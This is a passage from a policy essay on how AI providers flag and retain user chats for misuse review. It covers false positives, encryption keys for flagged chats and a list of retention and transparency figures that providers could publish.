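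Innocent users would have a different problem. Suppose OpenAI received only the signal "violence, high severity" about the novelist's account. Its staff couldn't see that the victim was fictional, so they would have to ignore the signal, ban her because of it, or ask her to show them the chapter. If most flags are mistakes, as in the first row of the example, asking for the text would mean making many harmless people hand over private writing to prove their innocence. When OpenAI previewed the system, The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that there were few details on how it would handle false positives. Business customers have staff who can sort these out, but most consumers have no comparable help.

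Managing keys is also difficult, because people lose phones and forget passwords, and a provider that can restore a lost key can usually also use it. In a conference talk, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds privacy-preserving infrastructure, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems of such systems (Tetali, in *Improving Safety with Privacy*).

Part of the design could still work for consumers. A provider could encrypt each flagged chat separately, let reviewers unlock it only for a stated reason, and permanently record each access. If no reviewer confirmed a violation within a set period, the provider could destroy the key, making the text unreadable even in old backups. This would be a weaker promise than the one OpenAI makes to businesses, because the provider could still read the chat during that period. But it would protect the novelist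 much better than a rule that keeps her text in readable form for two years after a mistake.

### What a provider should publish

OpenAI already lists its detection methods and the kinds of action it may take, and Anthropic publishes its numbers of bans and successful appeals. To judge whether a retention period is justified, outsiders would also need the following:

- the longest period for flagged text and for scores, what triggers each period and when it starts, all in the privacy policy itself
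- how soon the provider deletes a chat that a reviewer has cleared, and what happens to a flag that nobody reviews
- how many chats its systems flag in a year, how many of those people review, and how many reviewers confirm as violations
- how many flagged chats it has in storage, and how many of them are more than six months old
- how often a chat older than six months helped it to stop an attack, decide an appeal or answer the police
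- whether it corrects or deletes old scores when it replaces a classifier
- every purpose for which it may use flagged chats, including training, and whether a new purpose applies to chats it already has
- who can open a flagged chat, how often they did so in the past year, and whether the user can find out
- how many flagged chats it has disclosed to courts, police or private litigants, and how old they were
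- the results of an independent audit that checks whether it deletes flagged chats on time, including copies in backups and with contractors
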